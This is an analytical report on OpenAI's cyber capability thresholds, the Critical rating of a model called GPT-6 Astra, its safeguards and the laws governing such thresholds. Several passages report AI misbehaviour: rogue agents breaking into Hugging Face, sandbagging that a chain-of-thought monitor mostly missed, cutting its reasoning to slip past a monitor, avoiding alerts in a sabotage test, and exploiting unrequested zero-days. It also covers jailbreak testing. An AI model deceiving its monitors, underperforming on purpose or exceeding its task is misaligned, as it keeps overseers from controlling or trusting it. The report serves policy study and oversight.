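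The case against the thresholds is that they influence how much protection a developer builds before anything goes wrong. OpenAI's framework set its strictest requirements for release, and OpenAI had its strongest protections on released products. The July attack also resembled the novel attacks on hardened targets in OpenAI's definition of Critical, because the agents exploited previously unknown flaws in a working company's systems without human direction. The attack took hundreds of copies of the agents, and Hugging Face may not count as a hardened target. Even so, Critical is too late for a framework to start requiring safeguards during development.

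OpenAI came close to conceding this in August, when it wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". But a lower threshold would not have been enough by itself, because on 27 June OpenAI's staff had traced an alert to the right test and still let the run continue. The most useful change may therefore be the new rule that staff must pause a run after a serious alert unless they can show that the alert is false.

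## GPT-6 Astra, the first model rated Critical

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, less than two months after the break-in at Hugging Face, in which Astra had no part. It was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for hacking. Critical is the only cyber rating in the company's framework that can stop a model's development.

### Two conditions and a halt rule

Under the April 2025 framework, OpenAI rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

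- Working with the right tools and without human intervention, the model can find and build zero-day exploits "of all severity levels". It can do this for "many" critical systems that are in real use and "hardened".
- Given only a broad goal, the model can devise a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish.

A High model leads to more attacks of kinds that already happen, while a Critical model creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company feared that a single attacker with a Critical model could break into military or industrial systems, or into OpenAI's own.

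If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025, OpenAI had described what a High standard might involve but had not specified a Critical one, and it expected to update the framework again before any of its models became Critical.

That seemed a distant prospect at the time. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* said the Critical threshold "sounds extremely high". OpenAI had rated none of its models before Astra, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, above High. The company did not explain those earlier ratings when it warned about Astra, but its later tests show the gap between Sol and Astra. In one test, Sol broke into 1 of 22 targets and Astra broke into 10.

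### From suspicion to a finding

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of test results and expert opinion. It promised stricter security for work on the model and said it would ask government agencies and selected safety organisations to test it.

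This rating was precautionary, like the one OpenAI had given GPT-5.3-Codex in February. The earlier rating stayed precautionary, but this time OpenAI kept testing. On 1 September, it wrote that it now believed Astra met the threshold, and it released the model two days later.

The decision is easier to check now that it rests on a finding instead of a suspicion. An outsider can hardly dispute testers who say they "cannot rule it out", because they are describing what they don't know. But anyone can compare the claim that Astra meets the threshold with the published evidence and the threshold's wording.

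### Tests on published flaws

OpenAI needed harder tests because its newer models had saturated the ones behind the High rating. One was ExploitBench, which the British and American institutes had used in July. For each published flaw in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, OpenAI gave the agent the source code, a short description and the official fix, but no example of an attack.

Astra scored 100% on the 41 flaws, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. In July, the leading US models had exploited an average of 20 of the 41 to run code of their choice.

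Astra had five attempts at each flaw, and a single success earned full marks for that flaw, so a perfect score does not mean that every attempt worked. If all the flaws were equally hard, a model that succeeded in half of its attempts would still score 100% about 27% of the time.

Contamination is a bigger problem. The flaws in ExploitBench are public, so Astra may have learned about some of them during training. In one clear example OpenAI found, Astra failed to exploit the 2023 flaw that the task supplied, recalled a different flaw from 2024, and used that one to run its code. OpenAI acknowledged that such memories may have inflated the score.

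The company therefore built a second version from 20 high-severity V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. OpenAI reports that Astra ran code of its choice much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol on this set, using far fewer tokens. Astra also found two zero-days during the test, which the task had not asked for, and used them in its exploits. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain this. Astra had the permissions of a vetted defender for this comparison, so the results show more capability than an ordinary user could access.

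OpenAI also ran ExploitGym, the benchmark behind the July break-in, in an updated version that keeps agents offline. An AI judge checked that each exploit used the intended flaw, which OpenAI's scorer had not done in July. Astra again did better than Sol. OpenAI replaced the public grading method for SEC-bench Pro because it considered the method not accurate enough, so OpenAI's results may not be comparable with the 88.2% that Google reported for Gemini 4 Carbon.

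Astra's gains extended beyond browser code. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out how a compiled program functions without seeing its source code. Its 262 challenges come from 19 privately developed programs, so models are unlikely to have memorised the answers. With four attempts at each challenge, Astra fully solved 99.2% and Sol 68.7%.

### Tests on unknown flaws

ExploitBench and ExploitGym give the agent a known vulnerability, but the first condition for Critical concerns zero-days. OpenAI tested for zero-days more directly with Sandbox Bench, a set of 22 targets modelled on software in the company's internal systems. All but one of the vulnerabilities were zero-days. The agent received the source code and had to retrieve a flag from an isolated copy of the program.

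| Type of target | Number | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtimes, which execute other programs | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Parsers, which read files | 14 | 5 | 0 |
| Egress proxies, which control outgoing traffic | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 22 | 10 | 1 |

Such software forms the first layer around an agent. OpenAI said its security does not depend on that layer, because containers and hardened virtual machines surround the runtimes. A model that succeeds on Sandbox Bench has taken a step towards escaping OpenAI's systems, but it would still have to get past these other barriers. The result was still uncomfortable, because agents had escaped through weaknesses in shared services in July.

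The strongest evidence came from longer trials on a widely used browser and an operating system. In most AI-assisted security research, a human expert tells the agent where to look and steers it away from dead ends. In these trials, OpenAI's experts could supervise for safety and check results, but they could not offer ideas or influence the direction of the research. Astra had the target's source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents (helper agents working under the main one).

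Astra found several zero-days in the browser. After 29 hours, it had combined them into an exploit that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran code on the computer. The experts then discovered that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the official release. They asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview had exploited Firefox only in tests with the sandbox removed.

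In the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control within 12 hours. An attacker would first need access to the machine, which makes this exploit less dangerous on its own than the one for the browser. OpenAI wrote on 1 September that Astra had combined several flaws, but in the system card it reported that the finished exploit used only one of the flaws Astra found.

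OpenAI reported the flaws to the maintainers and withheld the products' names. It described its targets as "including" a browser and an operating-system kernel, which leaves open whether Astra also tried others and failed. Many such failures would make the two successes much weaker evidence.

### Irregular's assessment

Irregular, the security company that had tested GPT-5.3-Codex in February, tested Astra in isolated environments without public internet access. OpenAI published Irregular's results in the system card.

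| Irregular's test | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber: attacks on real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| FrontierCyber: the seven Elite challenges | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| CyScenarioBench: long attacks solved at least once | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| CyScenarioBench: average success rate | 59% | 27% |

Astra exploited zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. One let anyone read and change data in a widely used cloud database without logging in. Seven months earlier, GPT-5.3-Codex had solved nothing on CyScenarioBench. Irregular estimated that each success cost about a third as much with Astra as with Sol, assuming the same price per token.

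Two findings suggest limits to Astra's abilities. Irregular observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra's success rate at evading detection was 52%, almost the same as Irregular had measured for three OpenAI models in February. The challenges may have changed since then, but there is no sign that Astra was better than those models at staying hidden, a skill that matters in attacks on a defended network.

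OpenAI's experts had concluded that Astra could exploit hardened software. This need not contradict Irregular's finding, because "hardened" has no agreed meaning. OpenAI tested an operating system in "a hardened configuration" and the official release of a browser. "Fully hardened" suggests a system with every available defence switched on, which is more than most users have. Such differences are easy to miss. In the browser trial, OpenAI's own experts did not learn that some defences were missing until after Astra's first success.

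The test conditions also differed. OpenAI let Astra browse the web and work for up to 41 hours on a single target with dozens of helpers, while Irregular blocked the public internet. If Irregular also allowed less time or fewer tokens, Astra could have failed on targets it would have broken under OpenAI's conditions.

Chance may have contributed too. A model with a 35% chance of solving each Elite challenge would fail all seven about one time in twenty. OpenAI is keeping the setup of the targets secret while the flaws may remain unpatched, so outsiders cannot tell how much each explanation matters.

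### Comparing the evidence with the wording

The phrase "all severity levels" is the easiest to apply. A flaw's severity reflects how much damage it allows, so the phrase presumably requires a model to exploit the worst flaws as well as minor ones. Taking over a computer through its browser and changing anyone's data in a cloud database are both among the most serious outcomes.

The "many" requirement is harder to meet. The public evidence supports "many real systems" and "some hardened systems" better than it supports "many hardened systems". OpenAI named only two kinds of hardened target that Astra had broken. Astra also broke browsers, phones and databases in Irregular's tests and had ten successes on Sandbox Bench. But Irregular did not count any of its broken targets as fully hardened, and the Sandbox Bench programs were single layers taken out of a larger defence.

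Astra nearly met the "without human intervention" condition. The experts gave it no technical help, but they noticed the missing browser protections and asked for a second exploit, which an attacker could easily do too.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explained the rating in looser language, saying Critical means that Astra can exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". Astra comfortably meets this description, which replaces "hardened" with "well-protected", drops the reference to critical systems, and seems to allow occasional guidance.

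The second condition had little visible influence on the Critical rating. It requires a complete attack that uses a new strategy, and no published test had Astra attack a hardened organisation from start to finish. The closest evidence comes from CyScenarioBench, which measures long attacks under realistic constraints.

OpenAI was right to rate Astra Critical, even though a strict reader could have argued that it fell just short. The framework lets OpenAI judge the evidence as a whole, and waiting for Astra to break a third or fourth hardened product would have delayed the safeguards without changing what the model could already do. The rating is also more believable because OpenAI lost time and money by applying it.

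Failing a test has also become weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor that read the model's chain of thought detected fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so this isn't evidence that it held back in its hacking tests. But OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't detect such behaviour reliably, which is a serious problem for any future rating that depends on a low score.

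### Did OpenAI halt development?

OpenAI paused much, but never all, of its work on Astra. On 7 August, it suspended internal activities that did not meet its new security requirements. On 18 August, it wrote that some training and testing of Astra met the requirements, while "a significant number" of workloads were still waiting. The company moved safety and alignment work into the new environments first. On 28 August, four days before the formal finding, it restarted its largest planned training run, for future versions of Astra.

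Whether this satisfied the halt rule depends partly on when the rule took effect. If it applied only once OpenAI had found that Astra was Critical, it took effect on 1 September. On this reading, the rule never stopped anything, because in the post announcing that finding, OpenAI also described the safeguards that a Critical model needs and declared Astra's sufficient for release.

If the rule applied from 7 August, OpenAI needed a Critical standard by then or had to stop development. Its treatment of GPT-5.3-Codex supports the earlier date, because it applied the High safeguards to that model when it could not rule out that the model had reached High. The framework is less clear, because it requires extra safeguards during development for a model that OpenAI only expects to become Critical, but ties the halt to reaching the threshold.

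It is also unclear when OpenAI specified the standard. On 7 August, it listed measures such as isolated test environments, restricted network access, encrypted model weights and monitoring of all agentic uses of Astra. By 18 August, it had defined stronger isolation requirements and a procedure for responding to alerts.

The post of 1 September comes closest to setting a standard. Under the heading "Safeguards required for critical capabilities", OpenAI set two aims. The safeguards had to stop malicious users from developing zero-day exploits for hardened critical systems or attacking hardened targets, and they had to detect and contain harmful actions the model took on its own. The aims are clear, but OpenAI set no measurable level for meeting them. Its Safety Advisory Group and leadership used an internal OpenAI report on the safeguards in approving the release, but the published system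 card contains only a summary.

OpenAI treated the rule to "halt further development" as a ban on work that failed the new requirements. That is not the most natural reading of the phrase, but the policy is defensible because stopping everything would also have stopped the safety tests the decision depended on. A rule that ends once the company specifies a standard also gives outsiders little protection if the company can write that standard after seeing the model.

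Outside accounts of the pause differed. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models over hacking, and contrasted it with Anthropic's retreat in February from its pause commitment. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described the company as halting frontier training, which overstates the pause, since smaller runs continued. After the earlier Hugging Face break-in, some AI safety experts had already told the journalist Nolan that OpenAI might have crossed its own red lines, in which case a pause in August came too late.

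OpenAI seems to have kept the rule in a weak form. It accepted real delays and applied new controls before it was certain of the rating. But it did not stop development, and it released Astra without updating the framework, although in 2025 it had expected to do so first.

### The rule of 2023

Under OpenAI's first framework, the company could have released GPT-6 Astra only if safeguards had lowered its score from Critical to Medium or below.

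Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI can release a Critical model if it decides that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Astra might also have passed the 2023 framework's test, because its safeguards block most exploit development for ordinary users and that framework allowed restricted access to count towards a lower score. But OpenAI would have had to publish a claim that Astra with safeguards scored no higher than Medium, and outsiders could have tested that claim.

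The 2023 framework had a stricter rule for models rated Critical, but it also set a higher bar for the rating. Its first condition required zero-day exploits "across all software projects", and Astra's failure on the Elite challenges would have been enough to show that it fell short. The 2025 text replaced "all" with "many", which made the threshold possible to reach.

### The terms of release

OpenAI planned its safeguards around three catastrophes: a self-spreading exploit for widely used software, the disruption of industrial systems or other critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions of dollars. It considered how a malicious user could cause each one, and how Astra could cause it by acting without authorisation.

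The first safeguard is training the model to refuse. On jailbreak prompts about hacking, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The comparison favours Astra, because automated attackers had written the prompts to defeat earlier models. To check that Astra had not just learned the style of one attacker, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training. For accounts that OpenAI considers risky, the model also refuses most dual-use requests.

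Classifiers form a second layer. Some inspect Astra's internal activity while it writes. If they detect a likely harmful answer, the system stops sending text to the user until another check decides whether to block it. Four outside companies looked for jailbreaks that would unlock forbidden hacking help without making the model less capable, and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious jailbreak. However, OpenAI's automated search found new ways to get help with exploits, and the company added defences against them. This is better than the result in February, when testers found six universal jailbreaks in the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, although OpenAI's criteria may have changed since then.

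The third layer, which is new, is a monitor that reads Astra's chain of thought and actions for signs that the agent is exceeding its instructions. It can pause or end the conversation, but it runs while the agent acts, so harm can occur before it intervenes. It also cannot automatically pause some requests that developers send through the API, because the system cannot link them into one conversation.

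Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, Sol. It followed instructions about how to write its chain of thought, such as avoiding certain words, in 60.9% of medium-length cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol. In another test, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy and mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning. Astra then wrote much less reasoning, and the monitor missed attacks that it had always caught before. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught every attack. OpenAI's production monitor does see actions, but in a test of sabotage inside OpenAI's own code, Astra sometimes avoided triggering the highest alert level.

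Access to the most advanced hacking abilities depends on Daybreak, which is now another name for the Trusted Access for Cyber programme. OpenAI first admitted a small group of testers and planned to widen access in phases under a level called Daybreak Blue. Organisations apply for their teams, while individuals verify their identity and switch on extra account security. The effect on what Astra will do is large:

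| Type of request | Completed with standard access | Completed with Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Creating a proof-of-concept exploit | 2.4% | 92% |
| Cyber red-teaming, or simulated attacks | 7.4% | 76.9% |

With Daybreak Blue, Astra also completed all the tasks in finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities. In a separate test of a wider range of hacking requests, it fully completed only 3.5%, which OpenAI presented as a sign that even vetted users face limits. Still, the jump from 2.4% to 92% means that much now depends on admitting the right people. A criminal who steals a defender's account gains nearly all of Astra's ability to write such exploits, which is why OpenAI includes compromised accounts in its threat model.

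OpenAI accepted that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security. It said this was more friction than it ultimately intends, so it is likely to loosen the safeguards over time.

### The unfinished rewriting

On 18 August, between the first alarm and the formal finding, OpenAI promised to "evolve" its Preparedness Framework, partly to reflect the abilities of future models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) attributed the wider safety changes to the break-in and the finding that Astra might be Critical. Of all OpenAI's cyber ratings, Astra's has the clearest documented link to a change in the framework. However, OpenAI had not completed that change when it released the model, and the system card still used the April 2025 definition of Critical.

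Parts of a possible replacement appeared during the autumn. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI hoped these would eventually become safety cases, like those in aviation and nuclear power, and wrote that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices".

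This would make safeguards depend less on ratings, because a document would be required before each training run, whatever rating the model later received. But OpenAI described its guidelines as early and full safety cases as an aspiration, so the guidelines do not yet bind the company as a published threshold would.

OpenAI also announced on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Two days later, *Managing frontier AI risk* set out OpenAI's protections for research, internal use and public release. On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed safety standards for the whole industry in *People must remain in control of the future*.

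None of these is a new Preparedness Framework, and there is no sign that OpenAI had published one by early December. The *Frontier Governance Framework* deals with legal requirements, and OpenAI says in it that the company will keep using the Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks. More than three months after OpenAI announced the rewriting, the latest public version of the Preparedness Framework still required the company to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified a standard, but did not contain one.

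### Ratings after Astra

On 22 September, OpenAI released the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It rated both High rather than Critical and gave them the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 predecessors. They share the GPT-6 name and the same types of training data with Astra, so the different ratings reflect OpenAI's judgement of what each model can do.

The ratings of two later models are less clear. *Safety*, OpenAI's list of safety news, includes GPT-6 Cyber as a 5 November product announcement about "aligned cybersecurity agents", with no rating beside it. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November. OpenAI is unlikely to have rated a specialised hacking model or a newer Astra below the first one, but no public rating confirms this for either model.

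## Cyber thresholds in law and government review

OpenAI wrote its own Preparedness Framework and can change it at any time. New laws limit that freedom for the largest developers. The European Union and California expect these companies to define levels of dangerous ability and act on them, but let each company choose the levels. The US federal government has its own hacking threshold, but the threshold is secret and developers don't have to follow it.

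### Cyber offence in the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to do this. Companies that sign it get less paperwork and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance in other ways, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

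The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks, including cyber offence, which it defines as the risk of "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical systems". A model can add to this risk by making attacks much easier for malicious people or much more harmful, for example through automated vulnerability discovery. The definition therefore covers models that help human attackers as well as models that attack by themselves.

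The Code requires each signatory to define its own tiers for cyber offence and does not itself set a level of hacking ability. The tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. The signatory then decides whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for weak tests, later improvements and safeguards that fail. It may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it finds the risk acceptable.

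Signatories must also test a model at least as skilfully as the attackers they worry about would use it. A company could hardly justify testing with a small token budget if those attackers could use a large one.

The EU's AI Office receives each company's full framework, and companies must explain what changed and why with every update. The public may see only a summary, so outsiders often can't compare the companies' tiers in as much detail as the AI Office can.

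The Code dates from July 2025, before OpenAI treated any model as High for hacking and before Anthropic reported either of the two intrusion campaigns. It cites no hacking test or incident, and it does not link its cyber provisions to Big Sleep's first find, which was already public.

### Catastrophic risk in California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on those developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law does not cover a model trained with less computing power, however good it is at hacking.

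Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a serious crime such as theft, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
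- evade the control of its developer or user

Under the law, helping a person is enough when the harm involves a weapon, but a cyberattack counts only if the model acts almost alone. People approved every major step of the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, so a court might have found the human supervision meaningful even if the campaign had caused $1 billion in damage. The law's definition is closer to OpenAI's Critical level, which also excludes human intervention, than to its High level.

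The incident reporting rules are narrow too. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", which usually requires death, injury or harm on the catastrophic scale. The break-in at Hugging Face is not reported to have caused any of these. The one clause that might apply covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, and only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. The EU Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two days if a model disrupts critical infrastructure. The break-in fits the Code's wording more easily, if the Code covers a prototype that OpenAI never planned to sell.

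Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, but the law doesn't set those thresholds. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis of an earlier draft that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards". According to the committee's second analysis, legislators later dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue limit from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns.

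In its findings, the Legislature listed "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among the possible catastrophic risks, but the law mentions no specific model, test or intrusion. Although no connection is documented, Anthropic had described the extortion campaign a month before the governor approved the bill on 29 September 2025.

### New York and Illinois

New York came closer to restricting the release of models. Under the 2025 version of its RAISE Act, a developer could not deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage (Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*). The act defined this limit by harm, so a regulator would still have had to work out how much hacking ability made the risk unreasonable.

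Legislators then amended the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replacing the 2025 article with a new one. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the result as closer to California's law. Developers must write a frontier AI framework and review it at least once a year. They must also report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Enforcement starts in January 2027.

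IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* explains that an office in New York's Department of Financial Services will be able to make rules to implement the act. If the office used this power to specify what a threshold must contain, New York would have more say over the thresholds than California does.

Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028, it will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the kind of check that California dropped. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require such audits.

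### How a company's promise becomes enforceable

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. The requirement to comply makes the company's own promises legally binding. A developer that breaks its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can seek. The duty to comply allowed the Midas Project to argue in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken state law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without certain safeguards.

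The developer can still change its thresholds, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It also must not make materially misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

The penalty under these rules is small. Even for the smallest company with the full set of duties, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, also argues that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so the state has to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

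The duty also depends on which document a company names as its legal framework. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a separate Frontier Governance Framework for its obligations under SB 53 and the EU Code. The new framework's hacking tiers resemble the levels in the Preparedness Framework.

| Governance Framework | Description | Nearest level in the Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | Help no better than public resources, or material technical help with active operations that use known methods | None |
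| Tier 2 | Substantial uplift to small organisations by removing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations | High, which does not mention small organisations |
| Tier 3 | Zero-day exploits in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or new attack strategies carried out from start to finish | Critical, in almost the same words |

OpenAI also gives examples for each tier, which for Tier 2 include technical novelty, long and stealthy campaigns, and consistency. Consistency is not in the 2025 definition of High, but OpenAI had used it to place GPT-5.2-Codex below High. The examples therefore seem to reflect how OpenAI had been rating its models, though the company does not say that any test result led to them.

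The framework also mentions OpenAI's precautionary ratings as past practice, but does not clearly commit the company to take the same precaution with its next model.

OpenAI calls its tiers "measurable thresholds", as the EU Code requires, and says it sets the relevant performance levels in advance. But it publishes no score for any tier, so an outsider who knew a model's test results could not work out which tier the model belongs in.

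More importantly, the Governance Framework leaves out some of the strongest promises in the Preparedness Framework. It has no rule to halt development at Tier 3 and lists no specific safeguards for any tier, requiring only that OpenAI reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level before deployment. It applies mainly to models OpenAI has already released, and to internal use only in some cases. OpenAI was following a voluntary rule when it paused much of its work on Astra in August. California would have struggled to penalise the company for continuing, although a misleading public claim about the pause could have broken the law.

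Anthropic also wrote a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with SB 53, so the law's duty to justify changes does not seem to have applied when the company removed hacking from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

Companies may have reasons other than avoiding the law to keep separate documents. A company might be more willing to experiment with ambitious promises if it won't be penalized for a mistake. But separating the documents also gives companies a reason to keep the legal one vague, because a precise threshold is easier to violate.

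OpenAI rated Astra Critical, so the model should also count as Tier 3, the highest tier in the May framework. Because the EU Code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached, OpenAI would need a fourth tier to comply while Astra is on the European market.

### The federal executive order

The US government first expanded its testing agreements. In May 2026, the Commerce Department signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the new agreements as a sharp change for an administration that had prioritized rapid innovation.

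President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models reach that threshold, after consulting several other officials. The order does not mention CAISI, but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) thought the new process might build on CAISI's work.

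A developer can ask the government whether a model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. The order rules out any mandatory licence or approval. Crossing the threshold therefore triggers no required safeguards, and the developer can refuse the review and release the model anyway.

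Two weeks before signing the order, Trump scrapped an earlier version after objections from industry, according to CIO Dive. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that earlier drafts had set 90 days of early access. For comparison, Anthropic announced the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview 42 days after its staff first got access to an early version. A 30-day review could have fitted into that time, but a 90-day review would have delayed the defenders' access by weeks.

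Much of the order is about defence. It directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of fixes. It also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. In effect, this is a government version of developers' trusted access schemes.

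Officials finished the voluntary framework by the deadline but did not publish it. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) pointed out that the order classifies the testing process but not the framework. A White House official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The White House would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would use it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026).

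Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, based on leaked details, that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". It excludes open models, which is a serious gap because they are only months behind closed models at hacking. Once an open model catches up, anyone can download the ability that the government reviewed in a closed one.

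It is unclear how firmly companies have agreed to take part. Fortune (2026) reported that companies at an August meeting accepted the arrangement, but the White House announced no agreements afterwards, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Later that month, an NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the participating companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

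The secrecy soon led to a lawsuit against federal agencies, which Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, along with criticism from the group Protect Democracy. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

### What officials cited

Many observers connected the order to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The law firm A&O Shearman wrote that this model and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber had reshaped the administration's approach. It also noted that Anthropic expanded access to Mythos from about 50 organisations to 200 on the day Trump signed the order. TechTarget expected the review to focus on models like Mythos, which can find and exploit vulnerabilities by themselves.

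Outsiders have inferred a connection between the order and the Mythos announcement, and they may well be right. The order came eight weeks after the announcement and focuses on the abilities that Anthropic had described. But it names no model, developer, test or incident, and says only that advanced AI creates "new national security considerations".

The July break-in at Hugging Face cannot explain why the White House framework exists, because Trump had ordered the framework in June, with a deadline of about 1 August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the White House finalised it "weeks after rogue agents breached companies". Officials might have changed the contents because of the attack, but nobody can check this while the text is secret.

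Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick publicly cited one hacking test, the joint evaluation of Kimi K3. He used it as a measure of competition with China and did not connect it to a threshold.

International statements in the autumn focused more on incidents than on how capable models are. In September, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) includes British Prime Minister Andy Burnham's 30 November proposal for an international agreement that would include disclosing risks and incidents. An incident channel would be useful after an attack like the one in July, but it does not define how capable a model must be before a developer adds safeguards.

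### Should governments set the threshold?

| Measure | Who sets the hacking threshold | What follows when a model reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Developer, within the Code's rules | The developer must find the risk acceptable before going on |
| SB 53 | Developer | The developer must do what its own framework promises |
| Executive Order 14409 | Director of the NSA | The developer may give the government early access |

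One argument for a government threshold is that companies can change or remove their own. Google removed its tenfold cost figure, and Anthropic dropped hacking from its scaling policy. A law that only enforces each company's own policy cannot prevent such changes, and it puts the most cautious company at the greatest legal risk. A common threshold would also make it possible to compare models from different developers directly. Governments may also have better evidence, since intelligence agencies know things about real attackers and targets that companies cannot learn from public reports.

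The main argument against writing a required test score into law is that the tests change quickly. Within seven months of rating GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had retired two of the three tests behind that rating. A legislature would struggle to update a required score that often. The federal order avoids this problem by directing agencies to maintain a testing process without setting a score.

That flexibility comes with less public scrutiny. A classified threshold is harder for developers to train towards and gives attackers less information. But outsiders cannot judge whether it is sensible, and companies may not know early enough whether it covers a model they are building. A voluntary review could also become a condition of doing business. TechTarget questioned whether companies that sell to federal agencies could really refuse.

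The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outsider to catch mistakes. The NSA is also a spy agency, so it has uses for a strong hacking model besides defence. The article proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models, while cleared officials keep the final decision. These centres do not depend on money from AI developers and already have secure facilities. The extra step would take time from a review that lasts at most 30 days.

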